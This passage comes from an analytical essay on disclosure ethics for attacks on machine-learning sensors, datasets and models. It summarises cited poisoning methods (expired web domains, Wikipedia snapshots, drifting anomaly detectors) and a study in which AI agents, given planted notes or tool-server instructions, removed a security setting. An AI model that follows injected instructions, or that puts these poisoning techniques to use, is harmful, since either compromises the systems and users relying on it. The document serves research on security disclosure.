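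Biswas treats publication as the notice to the detectors' maintainers, because the detectors are public and their weaknesses are consistent with limitations already described in the literature. The first reason is weak, since open-source software is public too, and researchers routinely report its flaws in private because people can have the code without knowing about the flaw. There were also only two maintainers to contact, Meta and ProtectAI. They couldn't have repaired copies that people had already downloaded, but they could have prepared a warning or started work on a better version. One argument for publishing quickly is that users didn't need to wait for either maintainer, since they could stop treating a low score as proof of safety as soon as they read the paper.

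Zhang, Luo and colleagues are more cautious about the content of their survey. They state that they introduce no new "low-level" techniques and identify no new flaws in specific deployed systems, and they keep their descriptions conceptual. They also say in the abstract that they found 12 attack routes that earlier researchers had missed. The two claims are compatible because the first covers only "low-level" techniques. The survey offers new combinations of known ways to deceive sensors, but no new way to deceive any one of them. I think the distinction is fair, although the combinations might matter more to an attacker than another way to dazzle a camera.

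Their claim about deployed systems comes closer to requiring notice. They describe a design choice in Apollo and in Autoware, another widely used open driving system, and write that it lets attackers disrupt how a vehicle tracks other road users. They ran the demonstration on research software with recorded driving data, so they didn't show that either product would fail. Under the rule in *Nothing Breaks*, they could describe the design without notice, but would have to notify the developers before claiming that the attack works on Apollo or Autoware.

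### Four claims that can come apart

These statements draw on four claims: the attack isn't new, there is nobody to tell, publication adds little risk, and defenders benefit. Variations on the roadside microphone example show that any one of these can be true while the other three are false, but authors often write as though one implied the rest.

- A researcher tries a published laser technique on one company's microphone and publishes the settings that work. The attack isn't new, but the company is easy to find, the settings help attackers, and operators can't do much until the company redesigns the product.
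- A researcher invents a form of poisoning that works on any sound classifier and that no known check detects. There is nobody in particular to tell, but the attack is new and dangerous, and defenders can't yet use the information.
- A researcher finds a new attack on a discontinued microphone that nobody uses any more. Publishing adds little risk, but defenders gain nothing, and the maker is still in business and could be told.
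- A researcher finds a new attack on a popular microphone and a setting that blocks it. Operators who change the setting benefit, but those who don't are exposed to an attack that the maker could have warned them about.

The claims also support different conclusions. A benefit to defenders is a reason to publish, but it usually doesn't justify skipping notice, since a measurement is nearly as useful 45 days later. It does if people are already relying on a protection that doesn't work, which is roughly Biswas's situation. Having no one to notify is a much more direct reason to skip notice, and it is the best one available to Dahme, who attacked no one's product. The age of the attack matters mostly as evidence that publication adds little risk. The 250-document study shows that this evidence can be weak, because a new measurement of an old attack can change what attackers think is feasible.

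### Who decides that an attack is known

A critic can object that the author decides whether an attack counts as "known", and that the author wants to publish. *Confidently Wrong* illustrates the problem. Its introduction lists among the contributions "the adversary that weaponizes it", a program that exploits the detectors' weakness, but its ethics section calls the same program "not an optimized or weaponized tool". Biswas may well be right that the program is crude, but the paper takes credit for it as an advance and then plays it down in the section where novelty would create an obligation.

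Readers often can't check how an author reached such a verdict. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 security papers, of which 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Some described their decisions in detail, but the review found that the deeper ethical reasoning was rarely clear from the published text. The review couldn't include research that people decided not to publish, so it may miss some of the most careful decisions.

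A decent reply from defenders of publishing without notice is that an author can turn the verdict into a testable claim. Souly and colleagues name the earlier work that introduced their gibberish attack, so a reader can compare the two and see that only the scale and the finding are new. Biswas's phrase "consistent with limitations already discussed" is much harder to test, because almost any attack is consistent with some earlier complaint. A norm could reasonably require authors to cite the publication that introduced the method and list everything they changed.

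That reply is more convincing about the attack method than about the affected product. A citation can prove that an attack was public, but not that a particular sensor's vendor knew of it or realised that it applied. Readers also see the citation only after publication, when it is too late to give the vendor advance notice. *SentryBus* adopts the seemingly sensible rule that any previously unknown weakness in a commercial sensor goes to its vendor through coordinated disclosure. To apply this rule, the researchers have to judge what was previously unknown, and sometimes only the vendor could tell them.

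## The view that makers and operators should be told first, even of known attacks

If only a sensor's vendor can say whether a weakness was already known, a researcher can ask before publishing. Supporters of advance notice want roughly this in every case, even when the attack is years old, because they distinguish knowing that an attack exists from knowing that it works on a particular product.

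### Why an old attack can be news

A maker can't tell from the literature which published attacks will work on its product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of existing sticker attacks on commercial cars, in which 28 of 30 combinations had no effect and the other two worked reliably. A researcher who runs such a test learns something the maker may not know, and publishing the result without notice tells attackers at the same time as the maker.

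Attackers may also act on it faster. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. The operator of a roadside microphone may need months to send a technician, so a head start could matter more there than for software, although few people could reach the microphone within a day.

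Another argument concerns consent. A driver crossing a weight-restricted bridge probably doesn't know that a classifier is counting trucks, and never agreed to bear the risk of someone publishing a way to fool it. University ethics boards rarely represent that driver's interests. According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, they may decline to review vulnerability disclosures because their remit is studies of human subjects, or may lack the expertise to judge them. The researcher then decides alone how much risk other people should bear. Telling the operator first brings someone responsible for the bridge into that decision.

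The consent argument, though, supports giving notice and then publishing, rather than giving notice alone. Lent and colleagues retell a thought experiment in which researchers find a flaw in a medical device that many patients carry and whose maker has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect the patients' right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, but it would also worry them. The drivers on the bridge have a similar claim to be told, and may never find out if the researcher tells only the operator.

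### What conferences ask of authors

Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. A call for papers sets out what a conference wants and which rules authors must follow. The calls differ on disclosure, although Koch and colleagues begin by describing responsible disclosure as a requirement at all major security venues. Of the eight calls for 2026 that were public when they checked, two asked authors to disclose security flaws, two mentioned disclosure without saying which kinds of finding it covered, and four had no disclosure rule. The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of those four, had mentioned responsible disclosure in its calls until the year before.

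The strictest of the newer calls is for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its rule covers any vulnerability in deployed systems, with no exception for old attack methods. Authors must disclose by the rebuttal deadline, when they answer the reviewers' criticisms, unless the chairs grant more time. Reviewers can treat a lack of disclosure as grounds for rejection. So someone who got a published laser attack to work on a microphone now on sale would have to notify the manufacturer. Authors may also post a preprint while the paper is under review. They are expected to avoid needless harm to users, but are not explicitly required to notify the manufacturer before posting.

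The NDSS Symposium, another leading security conference, asks for less. Under its 2027 call, authors who describe a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" should report or at least discuss their plan for disclosure. A separate ethics section is optional. Authors are the first to judge what counts as high-impact, as they are with what counts as known, but reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics check.

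ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section from anyone who analyses real-world vulnerabilities, and gives responsible disclosure as an example of how to limit harm. For detailed guidance, it adopts the USENIX Security conference's 2026 ethics policy, which asked authors to consider who their research might affect, including companies, or to justify a different approach.

USENIX Security has since relaxed its own rule. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 meeting, strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every submission, but the organisers expect "established research approaches" to need only limited analysis. An established method can still reveal a weakness that a product's maker doesn't know about, so researchers who measure a known attack on a product people use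 should be careful about assuming that limited analysis is enough.

These rules cover only part of the field. They don't apply to preprints that authors never submit to a conference, and *Poisoned Acoustics* appeared as a preprint. Researchers also submit attacks on trained models to machine-learning conferences. IEEE SaTML, for example, invited "novel attacks on machine learning" for its 2026 meeting.

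### What authors report doing

Koch and colleagues also checked whether authors had reported the flaws they found to the people responsible. They compared security papers with privacy papers, which mostly reported apps and websites that seemed to break privacy law.

| Notice reported in the paper | Security papers | Privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responsible | 16 | 4 |
| Some of those responsible | 1 | 3 |
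| None | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 19 |

They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts. A security paper had to contain "vulnerability" and some form of "detect". A privacy paper had to name the main European or Californian privacy law and contain some form of "violate". They used all 19 privacy papers that matched. Too many security papers matched to use them all, so for each year they grouped the conferences by disclosure policy and drew one paper at random from each group.

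This method gives a group of two conferences the same weight as a group of five. Even with a simple random sample of 23 papers, the true share of papers with full notice could be anywhere between about 49% and 84%. The search words also favour papers about tools that scan software for bugs. Judging by their titles, none of the 23 is about data poisoning or sensor spoofing, so the result is weak evidence about sensing systems. Koch and colleagues could also count only the notice that authors reported, though they think unreported notice is probably uncommon.

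Two of the six security papers that gave no notice explained why. In one case, the latest version of the software had already fixed every flaw. In the other, the flaws were in blockchain programs whose owners were anonymous.

An argument by Koch and colleagues plausibly explains the gap between the two fields. They argue that a security flaw carries a presumption of harm, because somebody will eventually abuse it, whereas breaking a privacy rule doesn't always hurt anyone. By that reasoning, a known attack that works on a deployed sensor calls for notice, because the method's age doesn't reduce the harm. An attack on a model that nobody uses carries no such presumption.

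In a much larger count, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 papers, or 22% of those published in 2024 at the four leading security conferences, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The 22% is not a compliance rate, because many of the papers had nothing to disclose. Of the 839 papers that contained no discussion of ethics, most offered things like proofs, system designs or detection methods and reported no specific flaw.

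Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers contact vendors about the attacks they study, either across adversarial machine learning or for sensors in particular. The closest count is by Lent and colleagues, who searched an archive of language-technology conferences for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences for language models and other language technology, looking for any sign that the researchers had contacted a vendor, and concluded that responsible disclosure was "not widely adopted".

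That probably reflects a real difference in custom, since researchers in this field had little reason to think about vendors until recently. The count may also exaggerate the neglect, because some of the 80 papers propose only defences, and a researcher who attacks a freely downloadable research model may have no vendor to contact. A better count would include only papers that showed an attack working on a product in use.

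### Telling the maintainers of poisoned datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found people to notify about data poisoning, even though there is often no single firm to tell. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter training data and examined the consequences. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could actually alter the huge collections of web images and text used to train modern models. They described two ways to do so and presented both as new.

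One attack exploits the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers found that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they studied. Earlier work had shown that some poisoning attacks succeed with about that share. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. They estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned only a "not found" error, and they posted a notice on each site offering to return the domain if its owner had let it lapse by accident.

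The other way uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia also publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, which it builds by going through the articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before its turn can get the edit into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the website. The most accurate test would have been to vandalise articles and time the repairs, but Carlini and colleagues considered that unethical and used Wikipedia's public edit history instead. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles if nothing else, such as an account ban, stopped them.

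Carlini and colleagues then told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and suggested publishing a hash of every image so that users could discard any that had changed. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the download program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

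Advance notice suited this case for two reasons. Each dataset had a maintainer whom the researchers could reach and who could act on the warning. There was also little need for an urgent public warning, because the researchers had searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone was already using the expired-domain attack and found none. Others could run the same kind of search, since the result directly affects how long it is safe to wait before warning the public.

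Even in this case, private notice couldn't reach everyone. Three more large datasets appeared after the paper's first release, also without hashes. Nobody could have privately warned the makers of datasets that didn't exist yet, so publication was the only way to reach them, and it evidently hadn't persuaded them to include hashes.

### Describing a product and calling it exploitable

In *Nothing Breaks*, Yunze Han makes the duty to notify depend on what the researcher claims. Han studied AI agents that edit server settings. In the main experiment, the agent read a plausible note warning that an encryption setting meant to resist quantum computers was causing trouble for older programs. The agent removed the setting in all 40 trials with this note and in none of the 40 with a neutral one. The attack worked equally well when the text arrived as instructions from a tool server the agent had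 connected to.

Han then read the code and documentation of several agent programs and reported that three of them, Goose, OpenAI's Codex CLI and LibreChat, place such instructions where the model will treat them as trusted. Han didn't run the attack on these products, so the paper's rule would require notice only for a later claim that one of them is exploitable.

The same rule would be easy to apply to the roadside classifier. Suppose a firm states in its manual that the system retrains itself on labels from contractors without checking them. A researcher could quote the manual without warning anyone, but would have to tell the firm before writing that 48 wrong labels would make its system miss trucks.

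Han's rule keeps researchers from claiming more than they have tested, but it may protect users less than it appears to. The paper lists programs that trust a server's instructions and describes an attack that works through such instructions, and Han also releases the attack texts. A reader could combine these without discovering anything new. Han has gone a little further than the rule requires and has begun to notify the maintainers of one program that already filters these instructions but would miss an attack written in plain language. A better test might be whether a competent reader could go straight from the paper to a plausible attack on a named product. If so, researchers should probably tell its maker first, whether or not the paper calls the product exploitable.

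### Delay, legal threats and long lists of operators

Giving notice may not delay a conference paper at all, despite critics' concern that it delays warnings, because review takes longer than most notice periods. Submissions to the first round of USENIX Security 2027 closed on 25 August 2026, and decisions were due on 3 December. An author who wrote to the maker on the day of the deadline would have given 100 days' notice by the decision date, more than twice CERT/CC's standard 45.

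The objection is stronger for preprints, which authors can post as soon as they finish writing. A 45-day wait is then a real disadvantage, mainly for the public, since researchers can warn operators immediately. If attackers are already using the method, or people are relying on a protection that doesn't work, the researcher should shorten the wait or drop it. For most measurements of old attacks on sensors, the public seems unlikely to lose much by waiting six weeks.

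Telling a maker first also gives it time to threaten the researcher before the paper is out. Schneier recounted that this has happened in software, and it is a serious worry for researchers without a university's lawyers. But skipping notice only postpones the risk, because the maker can still make threats after publication. Reporting through CERT/CC helps somewhat, because the centre sets its own deadline and the maker therefore gains less by pressuring the researcher. Lent and colleagues note that researchers can also go to such a centre, or to a trusted group of specialists, when there is no obvious maker to approach and criminals would probably exploit a public report.

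There may also be too many operators for a researcher to talk to each one, since a road authority in every city might run the same model of microphone. Similarly, one of the 23 security papers in Koch and colleagues' sample reported only some of the flaws it found, because checking them all would have taken too much work.

Researchers have found several ways to report flaws when contacting everyone affected is impractical. One team in the sample found flaws in a large number of small apps that run inside a platform owned by the Chinese company Tencent, and reported them to Tencent instead of to each developer. Another, studying whether websites let users withdraw consent to tracking, notified only the 23 companies named in its paper. Lent and colleagues describe a study that scanned Ukrainian infrastructure during the war, whose researchers worked with a non-governmental organisation to get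 the findings to the Ukrainian authorities before publication. For a sensor, researchers might notify the component's manufacturer and the national transport agency. Coordinated disclosure requires only a reasonable effort to reach the vendor, so being unable to reach every operator does not justify contacting none.

These shortcuts all depend on someone who can pass on a warning or make a repair, and no one can do that for label flipping in general. Dahme could have written to Parineh, who published the Melbourne recordings and has worked on a roadside microphone system. That would have been courteous and might have prompted a useful check. But Parineh couldn't have fixed the problem for anyone else, so Dahme had no reason to delay the paper while waiting for a reply.

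## New attack methods: publishing in full or holding parts back

A researcher who invents an attack can't say it has been public for years, as Dahme could about label flipping, and has to decide how much to publish as well as when. The main disagreement is over whether to publish the parts that make an attack easy to repeat, such as working code, exact settings and altered firmware (the software built into a device).

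### The case for publishing everything

Secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find the flaw for themselves and the maker will fix it without public pressure. Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, argues that neither is true. He reasons that makers have little economic incentive to fix a flaw that mostly harms their customers, so they treat it as a public relations problem and hurry to fix it only when the publicity is bad enough.

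In Schneier's account, when private reports didn't lead to fixes, researchers began to announce that a flaw existed while withholding the details. Companies called these flaws "theoretical" and didn't fix them until somebody built a working attack. Companies started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published complete details.

The middle stage matters here because announcing a flaw without the details is roughly what supporters of partial release now propose. If Schneier's account is right, researchers have already tried this and it failed. Schneier is a committed advocate and gives no figures, but at least one well-known case illustrates the problem. In 2006 two researchers, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch, announced that they could take over an Apple laptop in under a minute. They showed a video of the attack and mentioned using a third-party wireless card, which left people unsure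 whether Apple's own hardware had the flaw. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) recommended an essay that used the title phrase to mean disclosing a flaw without really disclosing it.

Schneier also argues that coordinated disclosure works only while makers fear full disclosure. A researcher who promises never to publish the details gives up some of that leverage.

This reasoning is less convincing for sensors that nobody can repair. Schneier made an exception for critical systems of this kind in 2001, but he didn't repeat it in his 2007 essay. His point that secrecy stops people from judging their own risk still applies to these sensors. A road authority that knows its microphones can be fooled could put a weighbridge before the bridge, even if the microphones never improve.

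### Designing for an attacker who knows the system

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A user can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole design is slow and expensive. Kerckhoffs's principle, as the idea is now called, is a standard assumption in computer security.

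In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) applied the principle to data poisoning. They studied a simple detector of unusual network traffic, which averages past traffic to find a centre and raises an alarm at anything further from it than a fixed radius. Because traffic changes over time, the detector keeps updating the centre with new data. An attacker can therefore send data that lies just within the radius, on the side nearest the planned attack. Each piece of data moves the centre a little in that direction, until the attack falls within the radius and raises no alarm.

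Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre at every moment. They thought this realistic, because an attacker who can watch the same traffic can calculate nearly the same average. They could then work out the best possible attack. In one version of the detector, a new data point x changes the centre to

c + (x − c)/n

where n is a fixed number that sets how quickly the detector forgets old data. A point at distance r therefore moves the centre by r/n. If n is 1,000 and nobody else is sending data, the attacker needs about 5,000 points to move the centre by five radii. If the detector never forgets anything, n grows with every point, so each push is weaker than the last. Starting from 1,000 points, the same shift would take about 147,000. But a detector that never forgets is also slow to adapt when normal traffic really does change.

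Kloft and Laskov looked for limits that hold no matter what the attacker knows. They proved that an attacker who controls a small enough share of the traffic can move the centre only a limited distance. They found a similar protection when the operator won't tolerate more than a certain rate of false alarms. Publishing the attack does little to weaken such a defence, because the proof already assumes that the attacker has read everything.

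A defence that has faced only uninformed attackers offers no assurance against informed ones. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*. Wi-Fi sensing infers movement or breathing from the way people disturb radio signals. An earlier attack faked one feature of the signal and left an unnatural blocky pattern in the raw measurements, so a defender who looked for that pattern would have caught it. Kortz and colleagues instead reproduce the whole measurement of a real event they recorded beforehand, which removes the pattern. They point out that defences based on spotting anomalies assume that attacks produce them. Defenders who had tested only against the earlier attack would have had no reason to question that assumption until someone published a better attack.

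However, Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers. It doesn't show that publication is harmless when a product in use already depends on secrecy, and many sensors have nothing that works like a key. Some of the countermeasures Kortz and colleagues suggest would provide one. For example, Wi-Fi devices could encrypt the channel reports they currently send in plain text, or randomly vary their signals in ways outsiders can't predict. Either would help even against an attacker who knew about it, but neither protects equipment already installed without it.

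### A new method with no disclosure statement

Kortz and colleagues' paper contains no disclosure, ethics or artifact statement. They don't mention telling anyone before publication, and they don't promise to release code. The paper is still close to full publication, because it describes the neural network, the training settings and the search procedure in detail, and the attack hardware follows an open-source design. A capable reader would have to write their own software but wouldn't have to work out how it should function.

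There is a reasonable case for publishing this attack without notifying anyone first, because the researchers didn't attack a finished product and no single maker was responsible. They fooled three published methods for estimating a person's breathing rate and an activity classifier that they had trained themselves. But they also name a home security product that already uses Wi-Fi sensing, and trace one weakness to the Wi-Fi standard, which has devices send their reports unencrypted. The IEEE publishes that standard and can change it, and would have been easy to identify. Kortz and colleagues may have contacted the IEEE or decided that there was no point. They don't say which in the paper, though two sentences would have been enough.

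### Publishing the finding and keeping back the means

Schneier (2001) writes in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that Microsoft's Scott Culp wanted researchers to keep the details of flaws to themselves. Supporters of partial release would withhold only what would save an attacker the most effort. They would still publish that an attack works, how well it works and what might stop it. This makes sense if defenders can act on the general finding and attackers mainly need the tools.

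Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, showed that malicious code inside a LiDAR sensor could stay dormant until a light signal activated it, and could then hide real obstacles or add false ones. In one test, the attack caused an autonomous vehicle to hit an obstacle. Ouster, the sensor's maker, knew about the work from early on. It supplied the sensors, and its engineers helped put the malicious code into a special test version of the firmware. Hallyburton and Pajic stress that the test doesn't reveal a flaw in the products Ouster sells.

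The researchers released the code, trained model and data for a program that recognises people in LiDAR readings, which they had used to check whether false obstacles looked like people. The release includes 7,438 labelled samples from 44 recording sessions and the code that produced the labels. They also released videos of the tests in which they activated the malicious code from various distances. They withheld the original and altered firmware because releasing it would increase the risk of misuse and expose trade secrets, and the video of the vehicle tests because of a confidentiality agreement with a partner.

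Withholding the altered firmware probably slows attackers down. Hallyburton and Pajic had help from the manufacturer's engineers, which an attacker usually wouldn't have. An attacker who had the firmware would still have to get it into somebody's sensor, but would no longer have to write it. The backdoored models that Draganov and colleagues withheld would be much easier to recreate than the firmware.

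Because parts were held back, outsiders can't check the most important results. Hallyburton and Pajic write that their release covers what readers need to evaluate the paper's claims, but this seems overstated. The dataset contains only ordinary recordings of people, so readers can use it to confirm that the recognition program works, but not that the attack does. The evidence for activating the code from 300 feet away is a set of videos, and the public has no video of the collision. Readers are in a similar position to the audience in 2006, except that this time Ouster's engineers took part and could object if the account of the firmware were wrong.

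Readers also can't easily tell how much safety influenced the decision. Trade secrets or a partner's confidentiality would be grounds for withholding even harmless material. An author who gives several reasons should ideally say which would have been enough alone, since a reader who doubts the safety argument may still accept the legal one.

### Two tiers and a way to check the hidden one

Some researchers publish part of their work and share the rest only with selected people. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, describes 41 ways language models can come to treat untrusted input as instructions or permission. The public version contains the test procedure, the scoring rules, summary figures and cleaned-up prompts. Where a model had produced something like working attack code, Schwarz replaced the sensitive parts, such as file paths and system commands, with placeholders but kept the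 steps in order. Schwarz shares the full transcripts with the companies whose models failed, so that they can reproduce the problem and test their fixes, and with peer reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

A researcher with a new attack on microphones could copy this arrangement. The public tier might describe the kind of signal, the success rates and the test conditions, while only manufacturers and reviewers received the exact frequencies and power levels. Independent researchers working on defences would lose out, because they are in neither group and Schwarz doesn't grant them access automatically. Restricted material can also leak, as Project Zero found when makers passed its reports on to others.

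Readers also have to trust that the hidden material exists and that the author hasn't changed it since. Schwarz offers to give reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive, which deals with part of this problem. Schwarz doesn't specify a method, but a common one uses a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that Dahme proposed for training data:

1. The author joins the archive to a long random number, computes the hash of the two together, and publishes only the hash.
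2. Later, the author gives a reviewer the archive and the random number in confidence.
3. The reviewer computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the archive is the one that the author had at the start.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the secret. Suppose the secret were one of 10,000 plausible laser settings. Without the random number, anyone could hash all 10,000 and see which one matched.

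A match proves only that the archive hasn't changed. An author could invent the transcripts and then commit to them, so the reviewer still has to read the archive and check that the paper's figures follow from it. The commitment is more useful in a later dispute. If a company claims two years later that it was given different evidence than the reviewers were, an auditor can settle this without making anything public.

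If the author sends the hash privately to each recipient, two recipients could get different hashes for different archives and never find out. Printing one hash in the paper would prevent this and take one line.

### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

Withholding a method gains little if other people are about to find it. Schneier's case for full disclosure relies on such rediscovery being common, but in 2017 researchers tried to measure how often it happens and found only limited support for his view.

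In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of software flaws that were unknown to the public when one group built attacks on them. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else finding and revealing a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within the first 90 days. At those rates, if a researcher kept a flaw secret for three months, someone else would almost never have revealed it in that time.

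Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure in the same year. Using records of flaws reported in browsers and other widely used software, they estimated that independent researchers found about 15% to 20% of those flaws again within a year. In their joint conference session, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon noted that the rate can vary greatly with the length of time examined. The two groups also studied different kinds of flaw. Many people search popular browsers for the same bugs, while a private collection may consist of flaws that are unusually hard to find. According to Lawfare, RAND's dataset was small and possibly untypical. Its figures would also miss anyone who found a flaw and quietly used it. Even so, on the higher estimate, at least four in five flaws went a year without a recorded second discovery.

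AI has changed this for software. In April 2026, Greg KH wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that developers of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) were getting reports of the same flaw from different groups within a few days, before they could finish a fix. In May, Coopersmith added that maintainers of several widely used programs for internet domain names seemed to agree that there was little point in keeping flaws found with language models secret. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as calling such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret".

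The closest available figure comes from Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, who told The Register in *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia* that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. This can't be compared directly with the 2017 figures because it is a share of reports, not a yearly chance for each flaw, and some duplicates may concern bugs that developers had already fixed. The speed of collisions is more informative, since RAND found almost none within 90 days and the kernel developers now see them within a week.

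The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. A version without the AI rules made a similar allowance only for flaws that were trivial to discover or already public, such as those a widely available scanning program would find. The new guide also asks for a very simple form of partial release, in which people say they have a reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw, but don't post it and let the developers ask for it.

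It's unclear how much this protects anyone. The same guide says that AI tools can often write a reproducer, so an attacker who reads about the flaw may have one soon afterwards. The rule may gain the developers a few days, which is useful when a fix takes a few days but would be of little use for a roadside sensor that a technician visits once a year.

Sensor attacks may take longer to rediscover, though nobody seems to have measured the rate. Anyone can point a language model at the Linux source code, but discovering that a light signal can activate code inside a LiDAR requires the LiDAR, the light source and access to firmware that the maker keeps secret. People had been publishing attacks on LiDAR since at least 2015, and Hallyburton and Pajic still describe theirs as previously unexplored. But several other groups had already used similar reflecting panels to deceive wireless sensors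 before Kortz and colleagues did, so someone else might well have taken the same next step fairly soon.

AI could narrow this gap by suggesting which physical effects to try and by writing the control software, but attackers would still need equipment. For now, withholding firmware or exact settings probably delays attacks on a sensor longer than withholding a reproducer delays attacks on Linux. But sensor owners also need more time, so the delay may still be too short.

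### When a conference asks for the artifacts

Security conferences increasingly want authors to release their code and data so that others can repeat the work. USENIX Security, for instance, introduced a policy for its 2025 meeting that requires authors to share artifacts by default and justify anything they hold back. For a new attack, the artifact that best proves the result may also be the most useful to an attacker.

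Authors usually ask for an exemption in the paper itself, by listing what they release, what they withhold and why. Hallyburton and Pajic's "Open Science" section is a clear example. It would be more persuasive if it connected each missing item to the results that depend on it and offered reviewers another way to check those results. For example, the authors could demonstrate the altered firmware over a live video link while a reviewer chooses the distance and the moment of activation. This would reveal no code and be much harder to stage than a recording. The partner might also allow reviewers to watch the collision video in confidence.

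If conferences grant exemptions too easily, authors can cite safety to avoid having weak results checked. Refusing exemptions may force authors to choose between releasing a dangerous tool and publishing somewhere that doesn't require release. Confidential review avoids both problems, but it takes time and expertise, and reviewing an attack on a sensor may also require hardware that few reviewers own. Even if Hallyburton and Pajic released all their files, a reviewer without the right LiDAR could make only limited use of them.

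The misuse argument is much weaker for a measurement study such as Dahme's, where readers need the missing code more than attackers do. A conference could fairly refuse an exemption for such a study and still grant one for the LiDAR firmware.

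## Where the line between a known and a new attack falls

Conferences that exempt dangerous new attacks from their sharing rules need a way to tell new attacks from old ones, and so do researchers who skip notice for old attacks. Most attacks on sensors are partly old and partly new. A researcher may be the first to try a published technique on a particular kind of sensor or product, or may find that the technique costs far less than anyone thought.

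### Five degrees of novelty

The first two rows of this table follow Koch and colleagues' distinction between new classes of flaw and new attacks from known classes. They place both on a spectrum, but its other steps lead towards privacy research, such as checking whether cookie banners comply with the law, and are of little use for sensors. The last three rows are therefore an addition to their scheme, and other orderings would be reasonable.

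| What is new | Example | What a maker may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The class of attack | Kocher's side-channel attacks on cryptography | That this kind of attack exists |
| The mechanism, within a known class | Spoofing a microphone with a laser | That light can produce a false voice |
| The kind of sensor | Label flipping on vehicle sounds | That an attack from other fields may apply to its own |
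| The product | Old sticker attacks tried on cars now on sale | Which attacks work on its own product |
| The cost or dose | 250 documents to poison a language model | That the attack is within reach of more people |

The rows are ordered from most to least scientifically new, not by how useful they are to an attacker. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested existing stickers on commercial cars and invented no new attack, but someone who learned which two of their 30 combinations worked could skip the other 28.

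Authors who say they disclose no new attack usually mean the top two rows. Whether a maker needs a warning depends mostly on the fourth row.

### One vulnerability note for a whole class of models

In March 2020 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, on models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. Most modern classifiers learn this way, so the note covers a very large number of products. CERT/CC called the problem a "vulnerability in the algorithm" and wrote that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it.

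The note includes a formal definition. Let f be the trained model and x an input that it labels y. The model is vulnerable if an attacker can find another input x′ such that

- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than some arbitrary amount ε, and
- f labels x′ as y′, an arbitrarily different label.

This claim is imprecise because its truth depends on ε. If ε can be arbitrarily small, the claim is false for most inputs. Suppose a model scores a recording 2 points higher as a truck than as a car, and a change of size d can move that gap by at most 10d. Then no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. If ε has no upper limit, the claim is true of any classifier that ever gives more than one answer, since the attacker can replace the truck recording with a car recording. CERT/CC presumably meant a change too small for people to notice or care about, but the note doesn't give a number.

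CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended testing models against known attacks and using adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. CERT/CC also advised surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software. It warned that two other proposed defences fail against an attacker who knows about them: cleaning up the input, and hiding the information that attackers use to calculate their changes.

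CERT/CC notified no vendors, on the grounds that the note was generic and described no specific instance of the problem. The severity score is 0 only because every field used to calculate it is blank.

The note covers evasion attacks but not label flipping, so Dahme couldn't have cited it as proof that the acoustic attack was already known.

### What is left to disclose about one product

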